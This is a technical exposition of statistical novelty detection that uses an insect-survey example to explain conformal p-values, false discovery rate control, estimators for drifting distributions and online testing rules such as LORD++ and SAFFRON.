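Even an ideal score can't make up for missing information. In a catch of 10,000 from the example, 1,000 aliens and 2,250 nominal insects measure between 6 and 7 mm. If a team flagged everything in this band, 69% of its flags would be false alarms, and no other rule based on length would do better. With f = 10%, the procedure would therefore flag nothing in almost every catch.

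### When a perfect detector finds nothing

A limit on the FDR does not limit misses, and a conformal method can miss every alien even with a perfect detector.

Suppose a team has 1,000 calibration insects and a catch of 10,000 that includes 10 aliens. It sets f = 0.1, and its detector scores every alien above every nominal insect. Each alien then has the smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for ten alarms is 0.1 × 10/10,000 = 0.0001. About ten nominal insects will also outscore the entire calibration sample by chance and share the smallest p-value, but the limit for 20 alarms is still only 0.0002. The procedure flags these insects only if at least 100 share that p-value, which happens in roughly one such catch in 5,000. The team therefore almost always misses all ten aliens, and its FDR is far below 0.1.

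More calibration data would solve this. The smallest p-value is 1/(n + 1), and for k alarms it must be no larger than f·k/m, so

n + 1 ≥ m/(f·k).

With m = 10,000, f = 0.1 and k = 10, the team needs about 10,000 calibration insects, ten times as many as it has. With that many, the procedure flags all ten aliens and, on average, at least one nominal insect. Marandon and colleagues give this rule with k replaced by a number of alarms that the user can count on, or by 1 if the user can't count on any. Using 1 here gives 100,000 calibration insects. When there are enough clean data, they recommend a calibration sample as large as the batch.

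If the team finds a share r of its aliens and has few false alarms, k is about r·α·m. The batch size then cancels, and n must be at least about 1/(f·r·α). Collecting a larger catch does not help. For f = 10%, this gives:

| Alien fraction α | All aliens found | Half found | A tenth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
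| 0.01% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

The sizes are the minimums that allow small enough p-values, but a detector that ranks many nominal insects above the aliens will still find few aliens. If the survey with 5,400 clean specimens used half for training, the remaining 2,700 would be too few to detect anything at f = 10% unless aliens made up at least about 0.4% of the catch.

Calibration-conditional p-values need more calibration data. With the Simes-based adjustment, the smallest possible p-value is about 2·ln(1/δ)/n, or 4.6/n for δ = 10%. Detecting the ten aliens would then require about 46,000 calibration insects.

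### Doing without the split

Splitting the clean sample leaves fewer insects for each task. It also makes the list of alarms depend on a random choice, so two analysts with the same data and detector can flag different insects.

Bashari and colleagues reduce the randomness by repeating the analysis over many splits. Combining dependent p-values for the same insect usually loses much of their power, so they use *e-values* instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number with an expected value of at most 1 for a nominal input, so a large value is evidence that the input is alien. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they are dependent.

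The e-BH procedure is the counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. It flags the k insects with the largest e-values, using the largest k for which those e-values are all at least m/(f·k). This limits the FDR because each flagged nominal insect adds 1/k to the share of false alarms, and 1/k is at most f/m times the insect's e-value. Since a nominal insect's e-value is at most 1 on average, the expected share of false alarms is at most f/m times the number of nominal insects, or (1 − α)·f. The proof makes no assumption about how the e-values depend on one another. Bashari and colleagues' e-values satisfy a weaker condition, that the nominal e-values add up to at most m on average, but the same argument still limits the FDR.

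Averaging has a price, because an insect that only some of the splits flag gets an e-value of zero from the others. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, avoid splitting altogether. In the simplest version of their method, a team pools all its clean insects with the catch, trains one unsupervised detector on the pool and scores every insect with it. For a threshold T chosen as in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, an insect in the catch gets the e-value

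e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of clean insects at or above T)

if it scores at least T, and zero otherwise. Here n is the size of the whole clean sample.

The largest possible e-value is n + 1, and e-BH requires an e-value of at least m/(f·k), so the minimum sample size is the same as before. But all 5,400 clean specimens can now be used for calibration, which lowers the smallest detectable alien fraction from about 0.4% to 0.2%.

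In another version, each insect in the catch gets its own detector, and the team can choose the best of several models for it. Exchangeability still makes each p-value valid, but the p-values may no longer be positively dependent, since each comes from a different detector. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure exceeds its limit on the FDR, while e-BH stays within it. The main drawback is computing time, because a catch of 10,000 requires thousands of trained detectors unless shortcuts are available. A weighted form covers nominal data that have drifted in a known way.

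### Estimating the nominal share

The limit (1 − α)·f is stricter than the user's target f. If half the catch is alien and f = 10%, the actual FDR is at most 5%, so the team could raise more alarms and still keep the FDR within 10%. If the team knew the nominal share 1 − α, it could run the procedure with f/(1 − α) instead of f.

A standard estimate of that share, due to the statistician John Storey, counts the p-values above some cut-off λ, where few aliens should be:

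estimated nominal share = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m·(1 − λ)).

Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 insects have p-values above 0.5. If all 4,000 are nominal, then about 8,000 of the 10,000 insects are nominal, or 80%. The team can then use a level of 12.5% instead of 10%. This correction can break the FDR guarantee for p-values that are only PRDS, but Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds for conformal p-values.

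Aliens that look typical have large p-values, which makes the estimate of the nominal share too high. The procedure then becomes more cautious but still limits false discoveries, because that requires only a lower bound on the alien share α, which can be estimated from the data.

No single λ is best for all data. Gao and Roquain (2026), in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, take the smallest estimate over all λ and multiply it by a correction factor, since the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. The factor approaches 1 as the batch grows. A second estimator searches over intervals of p-values, so it can skip both the small p-values of obvious aliens and the very large p-values of aliens that the detector scores as unusually typical. Gao and Roquain prove that using either estimator keeps the FDR at or below f.

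They illustrate the gain with 1,000 simulated test points, half of them alien, and 1,000 calibration points. The plain procedure raised about 100 alarms on average. The first estimator gave a nominal share of 79%, which increased the alarms to 108, and the second gave 71%, which increased them to 113. The gain is almost zero when aliens are rare, because 1 − α is already close to 1.

### Bounds on the false alarms in one batch

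Suppose a procedure raises only true alarms in nine seasons out of ten and only false ones in the tenth. Its FDR is 10%, but a taxonomist who checks the alarms in the tenth season wastes all her time. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) therefore bounds the share of false alarms in the actual batch. Song et al. also point out that the FDR guarantee requires the user to fix f in advance. A team that gets too few alarms at f = 5% and then tries 10% loses the guarantee.

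Their method relies on the fact that the joint distribution of nominal p-values depends only on n and m, not on the insects or the detector. A computer can therefore simulate it:

1. Draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1, treat the first n as calibration scores and the rest as a catch without aliens, and compute the p-values.
2. Record what share of them is at or below t, for every t.
3. Repeat this many times and find a curve G(t) that lies above the whole recorded curve in a share 1 − δ of the simulations.

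With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of false alarms in the real catch is at most m·G(t) at every cut-off t simultaneously, so the team may choose t after looking at the data. Dividing m·G(t) by the number of alarms gives an upper bound on the share of alarms that are false. Song and colleagues tighten the bound by noting that raising t cannot add more false alarms than total alarms, and by estimating an upper limit on the number of nominal insects in the catch.

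The size of the calibration sample affects how tight such a bound can be. *Asymptotics for conformal inference* (Gazin, 2024) shows that a finite calibration sample multiplies the variance of the share of nominal p-values below a cut-off by about (n + m)/n. In a catch of 10,000, about 100 nominal insects have a p-value of 0.01 or less. The standard deviation of that number would be 10 with unlimited calibration data, but it is 14 with 10,000 calibration insects and 33 with 1,000. If 400 insects fall below the cut-off, then with 10,000 calibration insects one can say with about 95% confidence that at most 31% of them are false alarms. With 1,000, the bound rises to 39%. These figures are for one cut-off fixed in advance, and a bound that holds for every cut-off is somewhat higher.

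### Prediction sets that allow for unseen labels

The methods above treat aliens as coming from a different distribution. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, instead assume that the labelled specimens and the new one are exchangeable, and allow for infinitely many possible species. Under this assumption, a new species is one that was always in the river but that the team has not yet caught.

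A *prediction set* is a list of labels that should contain the right one with a given probability, such as 90%. For 90%, ordinary conformal classification computes a p-value for each known label and keeps the labels with a p-value above 10%. If the labels are species, a species that nobody has labelled can never be in the set, so the chance that the set contains the right label is at most the chance that the next specimen belongs to a known species. In one model with 100 labelled specimens, the next specimen has a 50% chance of belonging to a new species, so the sets contain the right label at most 50% of the time instead of 90%.

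Xie and colleagues add a "joker" that stands for every unseen label. To decide when they can leave it out, they test the hypothesis that the new specimen belongs to an unseen species. If M₁ is the number of species that occur exactly once among the n labelled specimens, the p-value is

p = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

The p-value is valid because the specimens are exchangeable. Suppose S species occur exactly once among the n + 1 specimens, including the new one. The new specimen then belongs to one of these species with probability S/(n + 1). If its species is unseen, then S = M₁ + 1 and the p-value equals this probability. So the probability that the species is unseen *and* the p-value is at most u is at most u.

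The formula is almost the same as M₁/n, the classical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing of the chance α that the next specimen is a new species. Labels and the stronger assumption of exchangeability thus make it possible to estimate α, which in general can't be done from an unlabelled mixed sample.

A refined version also uses the photograph. It trains a score on species that occur at least twice, so that specimens resembling them score high, and counts only the singletons that score at least as high as the new specimen. A specimen that closely resembles a well-known species gets a small p-value, and its set can leave out the joker. A second test checks for evidence that the specimen can't be any known species. If the evidence is strong enough, the set contains only the joker. The user divides the permitted 10% error among the two tests and the ordinary prediction set.

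The guarantee limits errors as a share of all specimens, so it does not limit the share of new-species specimens that are missed. Suppose a team has identified 5,000 randomly caught insects, 40 of which are the only members of their species in the sample, and allows the joker to be wrongly left out for 1% of specimens. The p-value without photographs is 41/5,001, or 0.8%, so every set omits the joker and the team misses every new species. The guarantee still holds because only about 0.8% of insects belong to a new species.

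Many real training sets violate the exchangeability assumption. The insect classifier's training set, for example, has 100 specimens of every taxon. Because no taxon occurs only once, the p-value for a new species would be 1/5,401, or 0.02%, and the method would almost never allow for an unseen species. The method needs a random sample of the net's catch, with every specimen identified, and it does not protect against species that arrive in the river after the team collects that sample.

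## Theorems for nominal data that drift

The theorems on mixed samples and on conformal p-values assume that nominal insects have the same distribution in the clean sample and in the net. Suppose a clean sample contains 9,900 mayflies and 100 stoneflies. The team then surveys a colder river, where stoneflies are 20% of the nominal insects, and catches 7,200 mayflies, 1,800 stoneflies and 1,000 aliens of an unknown species. The detector gives mayflies low scores and spreads the scores of stoneflies and aliens evenly over the same higher range.

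With the correct α of 10% and q = 5%, Liu and colleagues' algorithm predicts 8,910 nominal insects with low scores, but there are only 7,200. Its estimated alien curve therefore drops far below zero and reaches 5% only when the threshold is 65% of the way up the higher range. At that threshold, the team misses 65% of the aliens instead of 5%.

The conformal method instead raises too many false alarms. With f = 10% and calibration on the clean sample, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags the whole higher range and some mayflies, for a total of about 2,940 alarms, 66% of them false. Estimators of α count most of the extra stoneflies as alien and return 27%.

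A known species can also change its appearance. If young mayflies are black and the clean sample contains only brown adults, every method so far treats the young ones as a new species.

### Drift and novelty can look identical

Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, prove that without assumptions about the drift, no learner is guaranteed to beat chance. Suppose every insect in the clean sample is brown, and the catch is half black and half green. In one river, the black insects are a known species that has changed colour and the green ones are alien. In another river, the roles are reversed. Both rivers produce the same data, so an algorithm returns the same classifier for both. If that classifier has an error of 20% in one river, it has an error of 80% in the other. The two errors always average 50%, so the expected error is at least 50% in one of the rivers. Yet a perfect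 classifier exists for each river, because colour completely separates the known insects from the alien ones.

In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of data, clean photographs and an unlabelled mixture, to look for photographs of known classes that have drifted. They can do this because they assume that the unfamiliar part of the mixture is drift, whereas novelty detection assumes that it comes from novel classes.

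### Weighted conformal p-values

One remedy is to weight the clean sample so that it resembles the nominal insects in the new river. Each input x gets the weight w(x) = h_0*(x)/h_0(x), where h_0 is the density of nominal inputs in the clean data and h_0* is their density at deployment. A stonefly has a weight of 20%/1% = 20, and a mayfly 80%/99% ≈ 0.81.

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, count calibration inputs by weight. With higher scores for stranger inputs, the p-value of a new input x with score s is

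p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs that score s or higher) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. For a stonefly in the middle of the higher range, 50 calibration stoneflies score higher. Its ordinary p-value is 51/10,001, or 0.5%, and its weighted p-value is 1,020/10,020, or 10.2%. The weighted p-value is valid because, if we know the n + 1 insects but not their order, the probability that any one of them is the new insect is proportional to its weight.

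Weighting corrects the false alarms in the colder river. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure now estimates that 71% of the insects in the higher range are false alarms and flags none of them. The true figure is 64%, so only a better detector could find these aliens.

Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set. No stonefly can have a p-value below 20/10,020, or 0.2%, which is twenty times the ordinary minimum. The problem is worst when clean data are scarce, the case that *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) studies. Weighting cannot help with the black mayflies, because the clean sample contains none. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that the method needs the old and new nominal distributions to overlap.

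### Why the weights break the FDR proof

Bates and colleagues' proof for unweighted p-values relies on positive dependence, meaning that a low p-value for one nominal insect never makes the others higher. Weights can reverse this. Suppose the calibration sample has 100 insects, and one species has a weight of 10 while all others have a weight of 1. Ten insects with a weight of 1 score above the species with a weight of 10, and the rest score below it.

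Insect A scores just below the heavy species. Insect B scores above it, and five light insects score higher than B. A and B each have a weight of 1. If the sample contains ten heavy insects, A's p-value is 111/191 = 0.58 and B's is 6/191 = 0.031. If it contains only five, A's p-value falls to 61/146 = 0.42 and B's rises to 6/146 = 0.041.

Jin and Candès prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) within its target as the calibration sample grows, provided the weights stay bounded. They left the finite-sample case open. In *Almost Controlled*, Lim (2026) showed that the FDR can exceed its target in finite samples, using counterexamples checked in exact arithmetic. One comes from a related problem, in which a user selects units whose unseen outcome exceeds a threshold. With 80 calibration points, 8 test points and a largest weight 137 times the smallest,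 its FDR is 11.36% at a target of 10%. In the counterexample where every input is nominal, the FDR is 80.02% at a target of 80%.

The larger excess arises when a sample has too few heavy calibration points, which makes the nominal p-values too small. In the same samples, a block of other p-values falls below the cut-off, which raises the cut-off for everything else. The worst excess Lim found by search was 51% of the target, and it required a weight ratio of about ten times the calibration sample size. Lim also proves an upper bound on the relative excess, of the order of √(B·m/(n·f)), where B is the weight ratio. In the stonefly example this root is about 16, so the bound is useless there, although the real excess is probably small.

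### Weighted conformalised selection

Jin and Candès restore an exact limit with a longer procedure. For each insect j in a catch of m:

1. Compute its weighted p-value, p_j.
2. Add j to the calibration sample. For every other insect in the catch, compute the share of this enlarged sample's weight that scores higher.
3. Run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on these shares, with a zero in place of j's own p-value. Let R_j be the number of insects it flags, counting j.
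4. Keep j as a candidate if p_j ≤ f·R_j/m.

Suppose j is nominal, and we know which n + 1 insects are in the enlarged sample but not which one is j. Steps 2 and 3 do not depend on which one is j, so R_j is independent of p_j. The chance that j becomes a candidate is therefore at most f·R_j/m. A false alarm among R_j alarms counts for 1/R_j, so j adds at most f/m to the FDR. Summing over the nominal insects gives an FDR of at most (1 − α)·f, the same limit as without drift. This limit holds whatever distributions the aliens come from.

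But the final list may be shorter than R_j, in which case a false alarm would count for more than 1/R_j. A last step therefore drops candidates until no remaining R_j exceeds the length of the list. This usually drops too many, so Jin and Candès recommend first multiplying the R_j by random numbers between 0 and 1. They prove that the limit still holds.

The proof requires the true weights. For their selection problem, Jin and Candès show that if every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the FDR is at most γ²·f. Suppose a team thinks that stoneflies are 10% of the nominal insects when they are 20%. The team would therefore underweight stoneflies relative to mayflies by a factor of 2.25. Only relative weights matter, so γ is √2.25 = 1.5, and the FDR limit rises from 10% to 22.5%. The weighted form of Lee and colleagues' e-values also requires the weights.

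### Learning the weights from data that contain aliens

The weights must describe the drift of the nominal inputs alone. Sometimes they can be worked out from how the clean sample was built. Jin and Candès mention a reference set of normal financial transactions that includes extra female users to balance the sexes. The insect survey's training set has equal numbers of every taxon. If earlier surveys measured how common each taxon is in the river, those frequencies give the weights, as long as a photograph is enough to identify the taxon.

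Otherwise a team would estimate the weights from the new data, usually by training a classifier to tell clean inputs from deployment inputs. But the density ratio that such a classifier learns is

h_m(x)/h_0(x) = (1 − α)·w(x) + α·h_a(x)/h_0(x).

The second term is largest where aliens are most common relative to the clean data, which is where the method should raise alarms. In the colder river, the higher range holds 28% of the catch but 1% of the clean sample. A classifier that cannot distinguish stoneflies from aliens therefore gives both a weight of 28. The weighted calibration sample then has the same distribution as the whole catch, aliens included, so the estimated share of false alarms is 100% at every threshold.

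Easily recognised aliens also go undetected. Suppose a new insect resembles nothing in the clean sample, and the classifier gives it a weight of 90,000, while the weights of the clean sample total 10,000. The insect's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its p-value, so even if it has the highest score, its p-value is 90,000/100,000, or 90%.

*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) notes that weighting can in principle handle a shift that affects only the nominal inputs. The weight function is hard to obtain, but an expert could identify the insects in a random sample of the catch and estimate the weights from the nominal ones.

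Another approach works when the drift follows something the team records, such as the month. For example, an 8 mm mayfly may be normal in September but very unusual in May. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) weights each calibration input by how close its recorded variables are to those of the new input. To make the p-values exactly valid, the method measures closeness from a random point near the new input instead of from the input itself. Aliens cannot distort these weights, because the weights are not computed by comparing the two samples. The p-values lack positive dependence, so the method adds auxiliary p-values much as Jin and Candès do.

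Localising gives much weight to only a few calibration insects. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* therefore also uses insects from the catch, and corrects for the aliens among them with an estimated density ratio. A bad estimate reduces detections but does not invalidate the p-values, because the method treats the calibration insects and the tested insect alike. However, the paper's FDR theorem requires the recorded variables to have the same distribution in the clean sample and the catch. This would fail if the clean sample covered the whole season and the catch came only from May.

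### When only class frequencies change

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, allow the shares of the known classes to change in any way and a new class to appear, but assume that the distribution of appearances within each known class stays the same. The colder river satisfies this *open-set label shift* condition. Once a team knows that mayflies and stoneflies occur there in a ratio of 80 to 20, it can resample its clean specimens in that ratio and use the methods for mixed samples as if nothing had drifted.

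Ordinary methods for estimating changed class frequencies assume that the deployment data contain no new class. To apply them, a team would first have to remove the examples of new classes, but recognising those examples requires knowing the frequencies. Garg and colleagues call this a cyclic dependency.

Garg and colleagues prove that the class frequencies can be recovered under *strong positivity*, which requires every known class to produce some inputs that no alien or other known class produces. Suppose 30% of clean stoneflies have a wing pattern that no other insect has, and 540 insects in the catch have it. The catch then contains 540/0.3 = 1,800 stoneflies. The frequencies can also be recovered under *separability*, which requires that no alien looks like any known insect and that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. A weaker condition, that the second requirement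 holds within some alien-free region, is necessary but not sufficient.

Sanderson and Scott estimate α by subtracting the estimated shares of all known classes from 100%, so errors in those shares can add up. If each of 54 taxa is overestimated by 0.2 percentage points, the total is 10.8 points too high, and a true α of 10% comes out below zero. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, uses the separate estimates only for the relative frequencies of the known classes, where errors in the same direction partly cancel. It resamples the clean data to match those frequencies, then estimates α once with best-bin estimation. The same stage trains a classifier to separate the resampled clean data from the catch.

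They prove that the total error in the class shares shrinks roughly as √(k³/n) + √(k²/m) for k known classes, n labelled inputs and m unlabelled ones. With 54 taxa, k³ is about 157,000, so the bound gives little assurance for a training set of 5,400 specimens. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) also studies this kind of drift and treats the number of training specimens per class as fixed in advance, as in the insect data.

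The condition fails if young mayflies replace adults, because the class then looks different. Strong positivity does not solve this problem. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that once drift goes beyond class frequencies, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 50% in some case that satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier.

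### The scarcity-of-unicorns condition

Wald and Saria need no class labels and let the nominal distribution change in any way that keeps rare things rare. If something rare in the clean data (a "unicorn") becomes common among nominal inputs, a learner cannot tell it from a novelty. To measure this, they take every classifier g in the chosen family that flags at most a share β of clean inputs. The divergence is

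d_β = the largest value of 2·|P_0(g) − P_0*(g)| over all such g,

where P_0(g) is the share of clean inputs that g flags and P_0*(g) the share of nominal inputs that it flags at deployment. The condition is that d_β is at most some ε for a β that the user knows.

A classifier that flags only stoneflies flags 1% of the clean insects and 20% of the nominal insects caught in the colder river. At β = 1%, the divergence is therefore 38%. At β = 0.1%, a classifier can flag only a tenth of the stoneflies, and the divergence is 3.8%. At β = 0 it is zero, because every kind of nominal insect in the colder river also occurs in the clean data.

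Their learning rule follows from rewriting the overall risk. If M is the share of the catch that a classifier flags and r* its false alarm rate on the nominal insects in the catch, then

R = α − M + 2(1 − α)·r*.

The team can measure M and doesn't need to know α, because α is the same for every classifier. The team cannot measure r*, but r* exceeds the false alarm rate on clean data by at most half the divergence. The rule is therefore to flag as much of the catch as possible while flagging at most β of the clean sample. Blanchard and colleagues' detector uses the same kind of rule, but the proof that a small enough β protects such a rule against drift is new.

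Suppose each available classifier is a straight line that can separate either the aliens or the stoneflies from everything else, but not both. A classifier trained only to tell the catch from the clean sample separates the stoneflies, because they make up 18% of the catch and only 1% of the clean sample, while the aliens make up 10% of the catch. With β = 0.1%, a line can include at most a tenth of the stoneflies, or 1.8% of the catch, so the rule picks the aliens. With β = 1%, it would pick the stoneflies and miss every alien.

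Wald and Saria prove that with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the trained classifier's risk satisfies

R ≤ R_best + 4ε + 2(β − β_best) + sampling error.

Here R_best is the risk of the best classifier in the family, and β_best is that classifier's false alarm rate on clean data. The sampling error shrinks as both samples grow and increases with the flexibility of the family. The theorem also requires β to exceed β_best by at least √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) plus a term that depends on the family's flexibility, where n is the size of the clean sample.

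Meeting that requirement takes a lot of clean data when a known species has become much more common. With 10,000 clean insects and 95% confidence, β must be at least 1.5%. The divergence in the colder river is then 38%, and the bound on the risk is over 100%. With β = 0.03%, the divergence is 1.14% and the bound is 4.6% plus sampling error, but the clean sample must contain about 24 million insects. Even then, a risk of 4.6% at α = 10% allows a miss rate of up to 46%. An inequality designed for rates near zero would probably require far less data, as it would for Liu and colleagues' theorem.

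CoNoC (Constrained Novel Category detection) implements the rule. It trains several classifiers, each of which must flag a different minimum share of the catch while flagging as little of the clean sample as possible. From those that flag less than β of the held-out clean data, it picks the one that flags the largest share of the held-out catch. Directly maximising the flagged share worked badly, because the classifier also learned to flag the known insects in the catch. The theorem covers the ideal rule, while the training uses smooth approximations.

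The user has to choose β and justify ε. Wald and Saria suggest measuring the divergence between two hospitals when neither has a new patient group. A survey team could compare two rivers that have no new species, but it would have to assume that the next river differs no more than those two do.

*Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) later extended the rule to networks, such as networks of products that people buy together, where links between items help to separate the new category. Chaudhari and colleagues also adapted it to models with more parameters than training examples, for which Wald and Saria's bound no longer applies. They assume that every nominal input at deployment, but no alien, could have occurred in the clean data.

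*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves a finite-sample result for a related rule. Its algorithm divides the feature space into small boxes and discards clean examples from any box that contains no deployment data, which removes species absent from the new river. Among the classifiers that accept every remaining clean example, it picks the one that accepts the smallest share of the catch. The theorem requires a gap between nominal inputs and aliens, and a ratio of clean to deployment frequency of at least r for every kind of nominal input. For the stoneflies, this ratio is 1%/20% = 0.05. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and a gap of 0.1, there are about 10¹⁵ boxes, so the method would discard most clean insects unless the data fall in very few boxes.

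### What each assumption requires a user to know

| Approach | Drift it allows | What the user must know | What the theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformalised selection (Jin and Candès) | Any change in how common each kind of clean input is | The weight of every input, unaffected by aliens | FDR |
| Open-set label shift (Garg and colleagues) | Changed class frequencies | Labels for the clean data, and that each class has inputs that no alien shares | Error in the estimated class shares, including α |
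| Scarcity of unicorns (Wald and Saria) | Any change that keeps rare inputs rare | β and a limit on the divergence | Overall risk, compared with the best classifier |
| Gap and frequency ratio (*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*) | Changed frequencies, within a fixed ratio | The size of the gap, the ratio and a minimum nominal share | Overall risk |

None of these theorems bounds the miss rate directly. An expert who identifies a random sample of the catch could supply the weights or the class frequencies, and would also find some aliens. The earlier binomial bound on the miss rate needs only the scores of those labelled aliens, so it holds however much the nominal insects have drifted.

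## Theorems for input streams

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values in a catch before it can flag any insect. Suppose a camera in the river instead photographs insects one at a time, and a gate must either hold each one for the taxonomist or let it go. In the earlier batch of ten, the procedure flagged the insect with a p-value of 0.07 only because another insect had 0.08. If the gate has already released the first insect when the second arrives, the procedure flags the first too late to hold it.

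Rerunning the procedure on all insects so far does not help, because it can keep changing past decisions (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022, *Online multiple hypothesis testing*). A fixed cut-off does not limit the FDR. Cut-offs that add up to f do, because they limit the chance of even one false alarm in an endless stream to f. But they must shrink towards zero, so after a while almost no alien can raise an alarm.

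### A budget that alarms refill

In 2008 Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed *alpha-investing*, in which each test spends part of a budget and each alarm pays some of it back. (The "alpha" is the usual symbol for a significance level and has nothing to do with the alien fraction.) LORD++ is a widely used rule of this kind. The user chooses f, a starting budget s₀ below f, and a list of weights γ₁, γ₂, … that never increase and add up to 1. If earlier alarms occurred at insects τ₁, τ₂, …, the cut-off for insect t is

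L_t = s₀·γ_t + (f − s₀)·γ_(t−τ₁) + f·(γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …),

and the insect raises an alarm if its p-value is at most L_t.

Here is a run with f = 10%, s₀ = 5% and weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, with γ_k = 1/(k(k + 1)):

| Insect | p-value | Cut-off | Alarm? | Sum of cut-offs so far ÷ alarms so far (at least 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0250 | No | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0083 | No | 3.3% |
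| 3 | 0.002 | 0.0042 | Yes | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.0275 | No | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 3.8% |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.0554 | No | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.0201 | No | 7.5% |

The order of arrival matters. Insect 7 would have raised an alarm one place earlier, just after the second alarm had refilled the budget.

The last column shows why the FDR is limited. The probability that a nominal insect raises an alarm is at most its cut-off, so the expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the cut-offs. The first alarm brings the total budget up to f, and each later alarm adds another f. The sum of the cut-offs therefore never exceeds f times the number of alarms, and the last column stays at or below 10% however long the stream runs.

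### Rules that charge less or need weaker assumptions

LORD++ deducts from the budget for every test, including tests on aliens, which cannot produce a false alarm. SAFFRON, a later rule, deducts only when the p-value is above a threshold λ. With λ = ½, it deducts twice the test's cut-off for a p-value above ½ and nothing for a smaller one. The average deduction for a nominal insect stays the same, but most aliens use no budget. ADDIS also exempts large p-values. With typical settings, it deducts four times the cut-off for a p-value between ¼ and ½, and nothing otherwise. This saves budget when nominal p-values tend to be larger than uniform ones. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) note in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that both rules improve on LORD only slightly, and only when aliens are a large share of the stream, typically more than half.

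A taxonomist who checks the alarms can also help save budget. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) return the budget used to test any insect that turns out to be alien, and spread it over later tests. If insect 5 is a confirmed alien, 0.01 goes back into the budget. When aliens are rare, nearly all the budget is used on nominal insects, so these returns add little.

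Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, use e-values instead of p-values. Their rule e-LORD raises an alarm when the e-value is at least 1/L_t, and it chooses the cut-offs so that

L₁/(R₀ + 1) + L₂/(R₁ + 1) + L₃/(R₂ + 1) + … ≤ f,

where R_(t−1) is the number of alarms before insect t. The proof is short. A nominal e-value averages at most 1, so it reaches 1/L_t with a probability of at most L_t. A false alarm at insect t makes the total number of alarms at least R_(t−1) + 1, so it adds at most 1/(R_(t−1) + 1) to the share of false alarms. Both limits are known before the test, so it does not matter how later e-values depend on this one.

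The drawback is that an alarm adds nothing back to the budget f. It only lowers the cut-offs of later tests, by increasing their denominator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first test use about 1/T of the budget when the user expects T tests. With f = 10% and T = 10,000, the first e-value must reach 100,000, and a conformal e-value that high requires about 100,000 calibration insects. After nine alarms, a test that uses the same amount of the budget needs an e-value of only 10,000. A second rule, e-SAFFRON, adds SAFFRON's exemption. An older rule by Xu and Ramdas, e-LOND, fixes in advance how much of the budget each test uses.

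### Quiet periods

LORD++'s cut-offs shrink until the next alarm. If no insect after the fifth raises an alarm in the run above, the cut-off falls below 0.001 at insect 18. With 999 calibration insects, no conformal p-value can be below 0.001, so from then on no alien can raise an alarm. This state is permanent, because only an alarm can refill the budget. With 99,999 calibration insects, it begins at insect 145. Researchers call this problem *alpha-death*.

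Rebjock and colleagues use weights that fall more slowly, but at f = 10% the cut-off 1,000 insects after an alarm is still only about 0.000004. No choice of weights avoids the problem entirely, because weights that never increase and add up to 1 cannot exceed 1/g at position g. If one alien arrives in every g insects, its cut-off is therefore at most f/g. For α = 0.1% and f = 10%, that is 0.0001, which requires about 10,000 calibration insects. This is the same minimum as for a batch, and it applies only if the rule has caught every earlier alien.

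Rebjock and colleagues keep the cut-offs above a floor by limiting a different error. They weight an alarm from s insects ago by dˢ, with d slightly below 1, and limit the expected ratio of the weighted count of false alarms to the sum of the weighted count of all alarms and a constant η. The cut-off then never falls below f·η·(1 − d), which is 0.001 for f = 10%, η = 1 and d = 0.99.

This limit is much weaker than it sounds when aliens are very rare. If one insect in 10,000 is an alien, a floor of 0.001 produces at least ten false alarms for each alien, so at least 91% of alarms are false. The guarantee still holds because the discounted counts are almost zero during the long stretches between alarms, which lowers the average.

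### Dependence between p-values

The proofs differ in how the p-values or e-values may depend on each other:

| Rule | What the proof assumes | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| LORD++, SAFFRON, ADDIS | Each nominal p-value is independent of all the others | FDR |
| LORD++, SAFFRON | Each nominal p-value is valid given the past information that set its cut-off | Modified FDR |
| LORD++, SAFFRON | The same, and the p-values are positively dependent | FDR |
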